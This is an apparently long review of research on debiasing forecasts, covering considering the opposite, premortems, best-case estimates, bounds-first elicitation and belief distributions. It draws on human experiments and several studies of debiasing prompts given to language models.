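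| Account | After explaining "improve" and "stay the same" | After explaining "do worse" and "stay the same" | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between | Slight improvement | Slight decline | High |
| Confusion | Middle of the scale | Middle of the scale | Low |
| Imagining more outcomes | Whichever outcome is easiest to imagine | The same outcome | High |

In the first two of the three experiments, explaining a second outcome reduced bias even when it was not the opposite of the first, and people went on to consider outcomes they had not been asked to explain. The third experiment showed that the alternative had to be plausible to reduce bias. In a forecast of UK growth, a weak month for retailers is probably a better starting point for an alternative than a volcanic eruption.

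On the first account, people settle halfway, so considering the opposite rescales the forecast. On the second, people imagine more outcomes, so they might revise heavily where the alternative is strong and hardly at all where it is weak, which would be an informed revision. Hirt and Markman's results favor the second account, but they compared people who gave one explanation with people who gave two and did not compare judgments with outcomes.

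However, one of Koriat and colleagues' analyses suggests that listing contrary reasons may only rescale confidence. People in the first experiment rated the strength of each reason they listed. Their confidence rose with the total strength of the reasons for the answer they chose (correlation 0.56) and against the answer they rejected (0.37). It was unrelated to the strength of the reasons for the rejected answer (0.03) or against the chosen one (0.00). The researchers suggest that having to produce contrary reasons lowers confidence in general, while people still rely on supporting reasons to decide which answers to be more confident in. But people who found strong contrary reasons may have switched to the other answer, which would hide some of those reasons' effect.

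### When too many counterarguments backfire

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that listing many counterarguments worked less well than listing a few, which suggests that counterarguments don't work only through their content. They studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think after the fact that an outcome was likely all along. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Most were told that one side had won, then listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won. A control group did not learn the result. The table shows the average probability students gave to the victory they had been told about, or to one side's victory in the control group. In the first experiment, students rated the chances of the other side, so those figures are 100% minus their answers.

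| Condition | First experiment (56 students) | Second experiment (79 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Result not given | 44.8% | 48.3% |
| Result given, no list | not tested | 58.2% |
| Result given, two ways listed | 55.3% | 54.3% |
| Result given, ten ways requested | 75.9% | 68.0% |

In the second experiment, trying to list ten alternatives left students more convinced that the result had been likely than listing none did. They found the task hard, and in the first experiment they managed only 6.7 alternatives on average. Sanna and colleagues argue that people took this difficulty as a sign that the war could have ended in few other ways. Listing two alternatives was easy, but the fall in the result's estimated likelihood, from 58.2% to 54.3%, was not statistically significant.

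Two follow-up studies suggest that listing many alternatives backfires because it feels difficult. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (Sanna and Schwarz, 2003), people listed 4 or 12 ways in which a football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently. Listing 12 made the known result seem more likely, except to people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, people who contracted their brow muscles while considering other outcomes also rated the known result as more likely, even though they did not have to make a long list.

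The participants in these studies all knew the outcomes of the events they judged, so the results don't show that ten counterarguments would make a forecast worse. But they suggest asking people for two or three good reasons instead of a long list.

The same mechanism is unlikely to affect a language model. A model can write ten reasons why UK growth might disappoint as readily as two, and nothing suggests that it experiences the tenth as a struggle. The finished text could still influence it, however. If the last few reasons are repetitive or far-fetched, the model might treat them as a sign that the case is weak.

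The greater danger may be that the size of the revision depends on how many reasons the prompt requests. When a person can think of only three reasons, that is some evidence about the question. A model asked for 20 will usually produce 20 whether or not the event is likely, so the length of its list reflects only the request. Its forecast may still drop further with every added reason. Asking for 2, 10 and 50 counterarguments on the same resolved questions would show whether this happens and whether the extra movement brings the forecasts closer to the outcomes.

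### Debiasing instructions for models

Two studies tested related instructions on models, though neither told them to consider the opposite. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, asked 60 questions with a relevant anchor, such as whether the world's avocado farms use more or less than a given volume of water each year, followed by a request for the amount. Another 40 questions came after an irrelevant number, such as the result of a slot machine. For relevant anchors, the researchers measured the effect as

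|median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor| / (high anchor − low anchor)

In the avocado question, the anchors were 3.65 and 10.85 billion cubic meters. If a model's median answers were 5 and 9, the index would be 4/7.2, or 0.56. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers counted a question as anchored if the index was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. For irrelevant numbers, the answer had to change by more than 20% on average.

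They tried several remedies on two small models that are now old. Three of them were prompts of increasing detail. The first told the model to think cautiously about the question. The second was a generic reflection prompt that asked it to rethink its answer and give a more accurate one. The third asked how it would assess the question if it had no reference value, and told it to set its own criteria before answering again. The table shows the share of questions on which each model was anchored:

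| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, relevant | Llama 3.1 8B, irrelevant | Qwen2.5 7B, relevant | Qwen2.5 7B, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 38.3% | 29.0% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Think cautiously | 38.3% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Rethink the answer | 36.7% | 41.0% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Set your own criteria first | 19.0% | 33.3% | 34.5% | 50.0% |

With relevant anchors, the results resemble those of Lord and colleagues. General advice did little or made matters worse, while a specific procedure helped. With irrelevant numbers, all three prompts increased anchoring in both models, possibly because a prompt about reference values draws attention to a number the model would otherwise have mostly ignored. The specific prompt also gave the models room to reason before answering, so its wording may not fully explain the improvement with relevant anchors.

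Less anchoring doesn't necessarily mean more accuracy. A model that always gives the same absurd figure has an anchoring index of zero. Huang, Bie and colleagues had the true answers but didn't report how close the models came to them. Their anchors were also fairly informative, since most lay between half and twice the true value. The true figure for avocados is 6.9 billion cubic meters, so a model that would otherwise have guessed 50 billion would get closer to the truth by following either anchor.

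Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested debiasing instructions on a wider range of biases. They used GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, and found that the effect depended on the kind of bias:

| Kind of bias | Example | What the score measures | Effect of debiasing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | An irrelevant number shifts an estimate | Agreement with the answer given without the biasing detail | −4.4 |
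| Information processing | The order of two products changes the preferred one | Choices that match a reference ranking | −1.1 |
| Social | A stereotype fills a gap in a story | Answering "Cannot be determined" when the story doesn't say | +5.9 |
| Response | The first option on a list wins too often | Independence from the order of the options | +40.5 |

Each effect is the score in a neutral condition minus the score in a biased one, so it may differ from what a user would gain by adding the instruction to an ordinary prompt. The largest gain is also measured on an odd scale, where a model that picks the first option half the time scores 100, while one that chooses at random, and so picks it 36.8% of the time, scores 74.

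The instructions backfired on the judgment tasks, which are the closest to forecasting. Even there, the score measures consistency, not accuracy, because it compares a model's answer with the one it gives without the biasing detail, and that second answer may be wrong.

A debiasing instruction can also contain bad advice. In a later part of the study, on the models' internal activity, the debiasing text included the claim that earlier examples of similar situations "do not reliably predict future performance". A model that applied this to UK growth would give less weight to how often growth had risen from one quarter to the next in the past, which may be some of its best evidence.

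## Imagining that the forecast has failed: the premortem

Someone who considers the opposite looks for reasons a forecast might be wrong. In a premortem, the forecaster assumes that it did go wrong and explains what happened. The idea is that people can explain a failure more readily when they treat it as a fact than as a possibility.

### Klein's procedure

The psychologist Gary Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, described the method as a way for teams to test a plan before they start work on it. The name is a play on "postmortem", an examination that comes too late to help the patient. A typical session has five steps:

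1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally keep to themselves because they might seem impolitic.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason from their list, and they go on until the group has recorded them all.
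5. After the session, the project manager reviews the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

The premortem is meant largely to solve a social problem. People who know about a plan's weaknesses often say nothing while the team is planning. In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software for military planners. A member who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting said in the premortem that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers had already found a powerful shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team adopted the shortcut, and the project succeeded.

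The premortem helped this team because its members already had the knowledge they needed. A person who forecasts alone has no silent colleagues to draw out, and neither does a language model in a single conversation. For a model, the nearest equivalent to the third step is to ask for a list of reasons in each of several new conversations, so that no list influences another.

Klein's procedure also ends with a better plan, and none of its steps produces a probability. A project team can often remove a cause of failure once someone has named it, but a person forecasting UK growth can't do anything about a bad month for retailers. A premortem for forecasts therefore needs a step that turns the imagined causes of failure into a probability.

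### Adapting the premortem to a probability

It is clear what failure means for a project, but less clear what it means for a forecast of 80%. If growth comes in at 0.5%, the event has not happened, but a well-calibrated forecaster should expect that one time in five. The forecast was a mistake only if the evidence available at the time justified a different number, which could have been 60% or 95%. A premortem has to cover both errors. For the question about UK growth, it could go like this:

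1. Write down the first forecast and the main reasons for it.
2. Assume that growth was 0.6% or lower, and list what caused it.
3. Assume that growth was well above 0.6% and that the evidence already pointed strongly that way on July 1. List what the first forecast overlooked.
4. For each reason on either list, estimate how likely it was, how much it changes the chance of the event, and whether the first forecast already allowed for it.
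5. Give the probability again, repeating the first one if the lists contain nothing new.

The fourth step is there because a convincing story of failure doesn't show that failure is likely. Suppose that a weak month for retailers is behind half of all the cases in which growth misses the mark. That makes it a good explanation of a miss whether misses happen 20% of the time or 40%. The premortem brings out what misses have in common, but the forecast depends on how often they happen. To get from one to the other, the forecaster needs

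P(miss) = P(weak month) × P(miss | weak month) + P(no weak month) × P(miss | no weak month)

Suppose a weak month has a 20% chance, and the chance of a miss is 50% in a weak month and 12.5% otherwise. The total chance of a miss is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 20%. A forecaster who had already allowed for weak months and said 80% should keep that answer, however vivid the story of failure. One who had forgotten about them and said 87.5% should come down to 80%.

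Skipping the third step and imagining only failure can bias the forecast. *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) reviews earlier research suggesting that people who imagine or explain an event become more convinced that it will happen. A one-sided premortem could therefore make failure seem more likely, whatever its true probability.

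A prompt that reads "your forecast has turned out wrong" pushes high forecasts down and low ones up. This can amount to rescaling toward 50%, which helps only if the forecasts were overconfident. The premortem prompt that Schoenegger and colleagues gave to models avoids part of this problem by asking for a story for each outcome.

### What the 30% figure counts

Klein supports the method with a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Klein, they found that people are 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for an outcome when they imagine that it has already happened. This would be an impressive result for a forecaster, since it implies that people became better at seeing what would cause an outcome.

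*The premortem*, a chapter on the method, points out that the 30% increase was only in the number of reasons people gave, and that Mitchell and colleagues did not assess how good the reasons were. Someone who would otherwise have listed ten reasons listed about thirteen, and the extra three could have been important, trivial or far-fetched. To find out whether people identified reasons correctly, researchers would need to check the lists against outcomes with known causes.

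The chapter describes a comparison between imagining that an event has certainly occurred and considering that it may occur. On this description, certainty was essential to producing the extra reasons. Looking back from the future usually implies certainty, because a sentence such as "It is August 14 and growth was 0.5%" changes both the date and the status of the event. The 30% therefore doesn't show that changing the date adds anything. A forecaster could keep the certainty without changing the date by saying, "Growth will definitely be 0.5%. Explain why." If certainty is what matters, this request should produce just as many reasons.

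Later research did look at the quality of what people listed. In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, an engineering thesis by Gallop, 101 experienced program managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six, some trained in brainstorming and others in the premortem. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. A panel of senior faculty then scored the risks for creativity and plausibility, and the proposed changes to the plan for creativity and usefulness. A risk or change counted as a quality result if it scored above 70 on both scales.

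The premortem teams identified significantly more quality risks and proposed better changes. The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check which teams had named the serious risks the original planners missed. The premortem teams did better here too.

This is the closest that premortem research comes to a test against outcomes, and it supports the method more strongly than the 30% figure does. But the teams didn't have to say how likely each risk was. A team can do well at finding risks by listing many of them, even if most never happen, while a forecaster who gives them all a high probability will get a poor Brier score.

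EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a best-practice report from an association of contractors that run US nuclear sites, reviews 39 premortems at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. It credits the technique with greatly improving project teams' ability to identify risks. This, too, is evidence about lists of risks, not about the accuracy of probabilities.

### Lower confidence in a plan

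People can list more risks without changing how confident they are, so researchers have measured confidence separately. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Each student worked under one of five conditions, including a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. According to *The premortem*, imagining that the plan had failed lowered confidence about twice as much as either list.

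Veinott and colleagues attribute the effect to the premortem's focus on reasons for failure and its assumption that the failure is certain. A list of cons has only the first feature, so the premortem's larger effect suggests that the assumption of certainty also matters.

The students then wrote solutions to the problems they had found, and their confidence rose again, most of all in the premortem group. That is reasonable for a plan, because a good solution makes success more likely. In most forecasts, though, thinking of a solution doesn't change the outcome. A remedy for weak growth, for example, can't raise growth unless someone in power adopts it before the quarter ends.

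Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, used a design closer to a second pass. They showed 53 students an email from a university's IT department about a possible security breach, which gave everyone five days to change their password or lose network access. The students rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the plan would succeed. One group then imagined that the plan had failed completely and gave reasons, another did the same for complete success, and a control group did an unrelated task. Afterwards, all the students rated their confidence again.

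Confidence fell most in the premortem group, with a standardized effect of 0.81. That is large, but each group had only about 18 people, so the estimate is rough. The group that imagined success did not differ from the control group. Similarly, Koriat and colleagues found that writing reasons in favor of an answer to a general-knowledge question changed little, perhaps because people had already thought of those reasons. If so, a premortem that covers both errors might still lower forecasts on balance, since only the story of failure would be new to people.

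In a second experiment with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference between premortems done alone and those that included group discussion. The effect on confidence may not depend on Klein's group setting, although a sample this small could miss a moderate difference.

Neither experiment shows whether the students were right to become less confident. They may have corrected their overconfidence, or they may have given a lower rating because they felt they should after spending several minutes explaining a failure. To find out, researchers would have to carry out many plans and compare the ratings with the results.

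### Pessimistic stories that leave the prediction unchanged

Newby-Clark and colleagues did compare predictions with results, using a task people are usually too optimistic about. They asked 81 students to choose an assignment due within three weeks and describe in detail how they would complete it. One group wrote a realistic account, another assumed that things would go as poorly as possible, and a third wrote a best case, which the next section covers. The students said when they would finish if events followed their story, then when they really expected to finish. After the due date, the researchers telephoned to ask when they had finished.

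| Average | Realistic story | Worst-case story |
|---|---|---|
| Problems mentioned | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| Finish if the story came true | 1.4 days before the deadline | 0.7 days after |
| Final prediction | 1.1 days before | 1.4 days before |
| Actual finish | 0.3 days before | 0.1 days before |
| Plausibility according to the writer (0 to 10) | 8.6 | 4.2 |

The students who imagined the worst wrote about far more problems, but their final predictions were no more cautious than the other students'. (The 0.3-day difference in the table could be due to chance.) Their predictions were no more accurate either. Across all three groups, the average student expected to finish 1.35 days early but finished almost exactly at the deadline, and 20% of students finished late, although none had expected to.

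This is the clearest human example of new text that doesn't change a forecast. The instruction was single-pass, though, because the students made no prediction before they wrote their stories. We can tell that the worst-case stories had no detectable effect only by comparing that group's predictions with those of the other groups, which were similar.

The stories contained useful information that the students did not use. Taken literally, the worst-case stories were too pessimistic by about 0.9 days on average, while the same students' final predictions were too optimistic by about 1.3. The point halfway between the two averages is 0.3 days before the deadline, about 0.2 days from the actual average. We can infer little about any one student from these group averages, but the calculation shows why averaging can work better than asking people to decide how much weight a pessimistic story deserves.

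Students may have felt justified in ignoring the worst-case stories because they did not believe them. Outside raters also found these stories less plausible than the others. If disbelief was the reason, a more believable story of failure should have more effect.

Newby-Clark and colleagues tested this in further experiments. In one, students wrote three different stories, none of which had to be pessimistic. In another, the researchers separately varied how plausible and how optimistic the stories were. More plausible optimistic stories had more influence on predictions, but pessimistic stories had little influence even when they were plausible, so implausibility can't fully explain their weak influence. In the last experiment, people predicted when someone else would finish, and they did take pessimistic stories into account. The researchers conclude that people are motivated to disregard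 pessimistic stories about their own plans.

That limits how far the result applies to forecasting. Someone who forecasts UK growth with no stake in it is in much the same position as the observers in the last experiment, and may well revise after imagining failure. A manager who forecasts when their own project will be finished is in the students' position. The same distinction may explain why premortems lowered confidence in the flu and password plans, which were not the students' own coursework.

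Who writes the story may also matter. In earlier studies that Newby-Clark and colleagues review, people became less confident after writing alternative scenarios, but more confident after reading scenarios that researchers gave them. A premortem that a language model writes might therefore affect a human forecaster differently from one the forecaster writes. Few of the reviewed studies measured accuracy. Alternative scenarios improved it in one, reduced it in another and made no difference in two.

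### Whether models can name what their forecasts depend on

A premortem is useful only if the reasons the model lists have some connection to what determines its forecast. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests a closely related ability. It defines a crux as a factual question on which a model's separate forecasts of the same event disagree, and whose answer could have changed their conclusions. For example, if forecasts about an airline disagree about how much a rival's bankruptcy matters, that question is a crux. The airline's cash position, even if important, is not a crux when every forecast assumes the airline has enough cash.

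The researchers used 59 games from March Madness, the US college basketball tournament, and 15 events from the forecasting platform Metaculus. They collected nine forecasts of each game and about 30 of each event, all before the outcomes were known. They then compared two lists of cruxes. A model predicted the first list without seeing the forecasts. A model made the second by reading the finished forecasts in pairs and extracting the facts on which they differed. The researchers drew 25 cruxes from each list, and a program sorted all 50 into groups of cruxes about the same thing. The overlap is the share of groups that contain cruxes from both lists.

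Some overlap would occur by chance, and more of it if the groups are large. The researchers therefore kept the groups as they were and shuffled the labels that showed which list each crux came from. With 25 cruxes per list, the chance that a group of c cruxes contains both labels after shuffling is

1 − 2 × C(25, c) / C(50, c)

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from n. That gives zero for a group of one, 51% for a group of two and 95% for a group of five. The average of these chances over all the groups is the baseline.

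| Source of the cruxes | Basketball: overlap | Basketball: baseline | Metaculus: overlap | Metaculus: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Extracted from one finished forecast | 18.8% | 25.1% | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The predicted cruxes fell below the baseline in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 events. (The baselines in the second row are lower mainly because one forecast contains only about 6 to 12 cruxes.) The baseline is the overlap to expect if both lists had come from the same source, so a result well below it means that the two lists systematically covered different things. It doesn't mean that the models would have done better by naming factors at random.

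In the study's example of a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, while the forecasts differed over how many turnovers Iowa State had forced in an earlier game. For the question of whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy, the predicted cruxes were about whether the company would keep enough cash, in general terms. The cruxes from the forecasts were about its score on a standard measure of bankruptcy risk and the restructuring of a rival, Spirit Airlines.

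Vague wording accounts for only part of the gap. When Reber and colleagues asked for more specific cruxes on the basketball games, the gap narrowed from 24.7 points to 16.4, but only because the baseline fell. The overlap stayed at about 17%. Missing information could explain some of the gap on Metaculus, where the predicting model saw only the question but the forecasting model could search the web. This is less likely for basketball, where the predicting model read all the scouting reports the forecasts were based on. The gap also appeared with three open-weight models, although its size varied.

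These results pool the answers to 11 prompts on Metaculus and five on basketball, so they can't show how well a premortem would do by itself. The models also predicted their cruxes before any forecast existed, whereas in a second pass the model can see its first answer. The second row of the table suggests that seeing that answer could help, since cruxes extracted from a single finished forecast came much closer to the baseline. On the basketball games, though, they covered only 28.6% of the cruxes found across many forecasts, compared with 37.8% expected by chance.

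The size of the gap is uncertain too. A second set of predictions changed it by about ten points on Metaculus. The matching program was checked against another language model's judgments but not against people's. The overlap also gives a minor crux the same weight as one that would reverse the forecast.

The study also did not compare the cruxes with what decided the games and events, which is a larger problem for anyone interested in premortems. If every forecast makes the same mistaken assumption, the forecasts don't disagree about it, so it is not a crux. A good premortem might expose that assumption, but in this study that would count as a failure to match. The low overlap is evidence that models are poor at predicting where their own forecasts will differ, but not that the factors the models name are irrelevant to the outcome.

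Another benchmark, CruxBench, comes closer to measuring relevance. As Reber and colleagues describe it, a model names a crux, and its score depends on how far a prediction market moves when the answer becomes known. The best model scored 0.016 bits, against 0.007 for a baseline that picks the time of the answer at random. Models can apparently name some factors that matter, but their advantage over the baseline is small.

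A forecaster who can get several forecasts of the same question can find out what the model's number depends on more directly by comparing them than by asking for a story of failure. Two fresh forecasts of UK growth might differ because one predicts strong retail sales and the other doesn't, which gives the forecaster a specific fact to look up. The forecaster can also average the forecasts. Reber and colleagues leave open whether people who see a list of such disagreements make better forecasts.

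## Giving the best case first

Another method asks first what would happen if everything went ideally and then what will actually happen, whereas a premortem starts from failure. For a kitchen renovation, the first question might be "In an ideal world, when would the builders finish?" and the second, whose answer is the forecast, might be "When will they finish?"

Giving the best case for UK growth means describing a quarter in which nothing goes wrong, without suggesting that such a quarter is likely. People sometimes use the same phrase for steelmanning, which is stating the strongest argument for a view before criticizing it. Steelmanning a forecast of strong UK growth would mean giving the best evidence that growth will be strong.

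The method suits quantities and dates better than probabilities. A forecaster might say that the economy would grow by 1.1% in an ideal quarter and then settle on 0.7% as a realistic figure. But the probability that growth exceeds 0.6% in an ideal quarter is close to 100% almost by definition, so it is of little use as a comparison for the realistic probability. The method also requires an outcome that someone wants, so a forecaster who doesn't care who wins a basketball game has no best case to give.

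In the original experiments, people gave the ideal estimate before making any ordinary forecast, so they had nothing to revise. To use the method as a second pass, a forecaster would answer the ordinary question, then the ideal one, then the ordinary one again. If the ideal answer matches the first forecast, that forecast left no room for setbacks.

### Predictions that assume an ideal week

*Unrealistically Optimistic Consumers* (Tanner and Carlson, 2009) bases the method on an explanation of why people expect too much of themselves. When people predict how often they will exercise next week, they unknowingly start by tentatively assuming they will behave ideally. They then look for information that fits this assumption, perhaps a free evening or new running shoes, and predict a high number. If they first have to describe the ideal week, they recognize that the real week will be different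 and test a more realistic assumption.

The results matched both predictions of this account. Estimates of behavior in an ideal world did not differ from ordinary estimates, which suggests that the ordinary ones already ignored most obstacles. People who first estimated their behavior in an ideal world made more realistic ordinary estimates afterward.

According to Duke University's press release, *Second, more realistic estimate can reduce planning and purchasing errors* (2009), people planned to exercise an average of 4.48 times in two weeks and later reported exercising 3.38 times. Their plans were too optimistic by about a third, or by more if they also exaggerated how often they had exercised.

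Tanner's dissertation (2008), which shares the article's title, reports ten studies and checks in several ways whether the second estimates were realistic. After giving an ideal estimate, people no longer expected more of themselves than of others. Their predictions reflected their past behavior more closely and were more accurate about what they later did. They also had more realistic thoughts while making the second estimate, which statistically explained at least part of the effect. The method also worked for people's views of their own traits and abilities, and less optimistic predictions could reduce what people were willing to pay for products such as treadmills.

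The comparison with later behavior matters most here, but predictions can improve in two ways. If pᵢ is a person's prediction, aᵢ is what the person does, and p̄ and ā are the averages, then

mean of (pᵢ − aᵢ)² = (p̄ − ā)² + variance of (pᵢ − aᵢ)

In the exercise example, the first term is (4.48 − 3.38)², or 1.21. Subtracting 1.1 from everyone's prediction, the equivalent of rescaling, would remove this term without any knowledge of who will exercise. An informed revision would also have to reduce the second term. The closer match with past behavior is weak evidence that this happened, because past behavior differs from person to person, but the match could also have improved because everyone's estimates fell.

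The same explanation might apply at work. Software developers usually underestimate how much effort a project will take, and Jørgensen (2011), in *Contrasting ideal and realistic conditions*, suggests that they may unconsciously assume ideal conditions. Jørgensen's remedy is also a two-step estimate, meant to make developers more aware of how realistic conditions differ from ideal ones.

### Other reasons the second estimate might fall

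Someone who is asked "How often would you exercise in an ideal world?" and then "How often will you exercise?" can reasonably infer that the questioner expects two different answers, and may lower the second one for that reason. This would improve a forecast that was too optimistic, but it would make an accurate one worse.

Answering another question first also gives people more time. In *Fast optimism, slow realism?*, Sjåstad and Baumeister (2020) compared fast and slow predictions in four preregistered experiments with 2,116 people. Fast predictions were more optimistic, and a delay of about 15 seconds reduced the optimism but did not remove it. In the last experiment, speed made people more optimistic about themselves but not about the average person. Asking about the ideal first might therefore work partly by making people pause, so a fair test needs a comparison group that answers an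 unrelated question of the same length.

An earlier experiment raises doubts about whether the method works for deadlines. In Newby-Clark and colleagues' study of student assignments, one group described a best case before making a final prediction, a procedure close to Tanner and Carlson's. The group's final predictions were similar to those of students who wrote realistic or pessimistic stories. If the three groups were equal in size, the reported averages imply that the best-case group expected to finish about a day and a half before the deadline. On average, students finished almost exactly at the deadline.

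The two results may be compatible. Newby-Clark and colleagues asked students for a detailed story, and explaining how something could happen tends to make it more believable. Tanner and Carlson's question takes only a few seconds. Newby-Clark's study also had no comparison group that made a prediction without a story, so all three stories could have reduced optimism by the same amount. But the students' final predictions were still far too early. In the press release, Carlson mentioned Boston's long-delayed Big Dig highway project and claimed that researchers now know how to fix underestimates of completion times, which is hard to reconcile with those predictions.

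### Realistic predictions that resemble the best case

Later research supports the idea that ordinary predictions lean toward ideal ones. In *The Best-Case Heuristic*, Sjåstad and Van Bavel (2023) asked 2,900 Americans for realistic, best-case or worst-case predictions about their health during the COVID-19 pandemic, their romantic relationships and a future presidential election. The realistic predictions were much closer to the best case than to the worst. In the fourth experiment, each person made only one kind of prediction, so nobody could adjust one answer to fit another. Even then, the realistic and best-case predictions were practically identical, and people made both faster than the worst-case predictions.

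Being closer to the best case isn't always a mistake. Suppose a builder could finish a kitchen in 5 weeks at best and 20 at worst, and half of similar jobs take 8 weeks or less. A forecast of 8 weeks is then a good one, but its position between the extremes is

(worst − forecast) / (worst − best) = (20 − 8) / (20 − 5) = 0.8

where 1 is the best case and 0 is the worst. Delays can be very long, but a job can only finish a little early, so a well-calibrated forecast will often be near the best case. The same applies to a rare disease, where the best case is no illness and the most likely outcome is also no illness. Only a comparison with outcomes can show whether a position of 0.8 is too optimistic.

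A position of almost exactly 1, as in the fourth experiment, is more suspicious. If the best case really is the best that could happen, surprises can only make things worse, so an average outcome can't match it unless surprises are very unlikely.

### Contrast or anchor

Naming the best case could push the forecast away from the ideal number, because the contrast reminds people that the world is not ideal. It could also act as an anchor and pull the forecast toward that number, as the figures mentioned to the car mechanics did.

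Tanner and Carlson's results favor contrast, since the second estimates became more realistic. But if ordinary estimates already match ideal ones, anchoring on the ideal number would not change them. The experiments therefore could not show how strong an anchor the ideal number would be when it is far from what people would otherwise have said. This could easily happen in forecasting, where an economist who already expects modest growth might raise their forecast after describing a boom.

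Asking different questions first would help to separate the explanations. The table assumes that people's ordinary predictions start out at their best case:

| Asked before the forecast | If it works as an anchor | If it works as a contrast | If it only gives people time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | No change | More cautious | More cautious |
| Worst case | More cautious | No change or more optimistic | More cautious |
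| An unrelated question | No change | No change | More cautious |

A cleaner test would give the same number different labels. One group of forecasters would see "1.1% growth in an ideal quarter", a second would see "1.1% growth, according to another forecaster", and a third would see no number. If people anchor on the number, both labels should raise forecasts. If they instead contrast the ideal quarter with a realistic one, the first label should lower forecasts. The test would need outcomes for which people's forecasts don't already match their best case, so that forecasts can move in either direction.

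### Asking for bounds before the best estimate

Some methods for collecting expert judgments ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best estimate. This is supposed to bring more evidence to mind and keep people from anchoring on their own first guess. Unlike the best-case question, asking for both extremes doesn't push the estimate in a particular direction.

Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, tested the order in three experiments. People estimated percentages, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head or the share of survey respondents who had petted a cat in the last three days. One group gave a lower bound, an upper bound, their confidence that the answer was in between, and finally a best estimate. The other gave the best estimate first. The table shows the average distance between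 the best estimate and the true value, in percentage points:

| Experiment | People | Best estimate first | Bounds first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 179 | 22.1 | 20.5 |
| 1b | 217 | 21.6 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 154 | 21.5 | 20.1 |

Mandel and colleagues tested three kinds of question in each of three experiments. All nine differences favored asking for bounds first, but only one was statistically significant, and they concluded that the evidence warrants skepticism. But pooling the experiments, assuming equal group sizes within each, gives an advantage of about 1.7 points with a standard error of 0.5. That would be a real but small gain, removing around 8% of the error.

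However, the gain is uncertain. After assigning people to groups, the researchers excluded over a third of those who had passed the earlier quality checks, because too many of their answers were incomplete or had a best estimate outside the bounds. If one order led to more of these mistakes, the remaining groups may not have been comparable.

The order made no reliable difference to people's confidence or to the width of their intervals. To compare intervals, the researchers converted them all to a confidence level of 80%. With a best estimate B, a lower bound L, an upper bound U and a stated confidence C, the new bounds are

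B − (B − L) × 0.8/C and B + (U − B) × 0.8/C

If someone gave a best estimate of 40% and was 60% confident in a range from 30% to 60%, the adjustment would widen that range to about 27% to 67%. Even after this adjustment, only 60% to 68% of the ranges contained the true value, whichever order people had used, so people were still overconfident when they stated both extremes first.

### Assigning probabilities to every outcome

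A forecaster could go further and assign a probability to every possible outcome, from worst to best. Earlier research suggested that this reduces overconfidence. When people divided 100% among a set of ranges, their distributions implied wider 90% intervals than those other people stated directly, and the wider intervals contained the correct answer more often.

Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the format was responsible. People who see ten empty boxes may feel obliged to put something in most of them, even if they think some outcomes are impossible. Hu and Simmons therefore ran ten preregistered studies that measured everyone's confidence in the same way. Participants predicted the results of football and basketball games or the preferences of other survey respondents. A randomly chosen group also divided 100%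 among ranges covering all the outcomes. Everyone then said how likely their own prediction was to be right or nearly right.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, building a distribution usually made people more confident. The table shows how much it raised the stated probability of being within five points of the truth, compared with making only a prediction:

| Task | Prediction before the distribution | Distribution before the prediction |
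|---|---|---|
| Other people's preferences (Study 3) | +4.2 points | +4.6 points |
| Basketball scores (Studies 9 and 10) | +5.4 points | +5.2 points |

People were already too confident. In one of the football studies, 37.7% of predictions were within five points of the score, but people put the probability of this at 60.5% on average. The exercise mostly rescaled confidence upward, which made calibration worse. It did not help people tell their good predictions from their bad ones, since the correlation between stated probability and accuracy was about the same with or without a distribution.

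Thinking about the extremes did not cause the rise in confidence. When people only ticked the ranges that might contain the answer, their confidence fell slightly in one study and did not change reliably in two others. When they ticked ranges and then assigned probabilities, their confidence rose again. Most people gave over half the probability to the three ranges nearest their prediction, and seeing this may have convinced them they were right. More than 60% of those who did both tasks assigned some probability to ranges they had just left unticked, which supports the suspicion about the earlier research.

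Implausible alternatives can also make a favored outcome look better by comparison, and a best case might do the same for an ordinary forecast. Someone who has just described a perfect quarter may see that a forecast of 0.7% growth is lower and feel realistic without having considered any particular obstacle. So it is worth checking whether the forecast changes, not only whether the forecaster feels more realistic.

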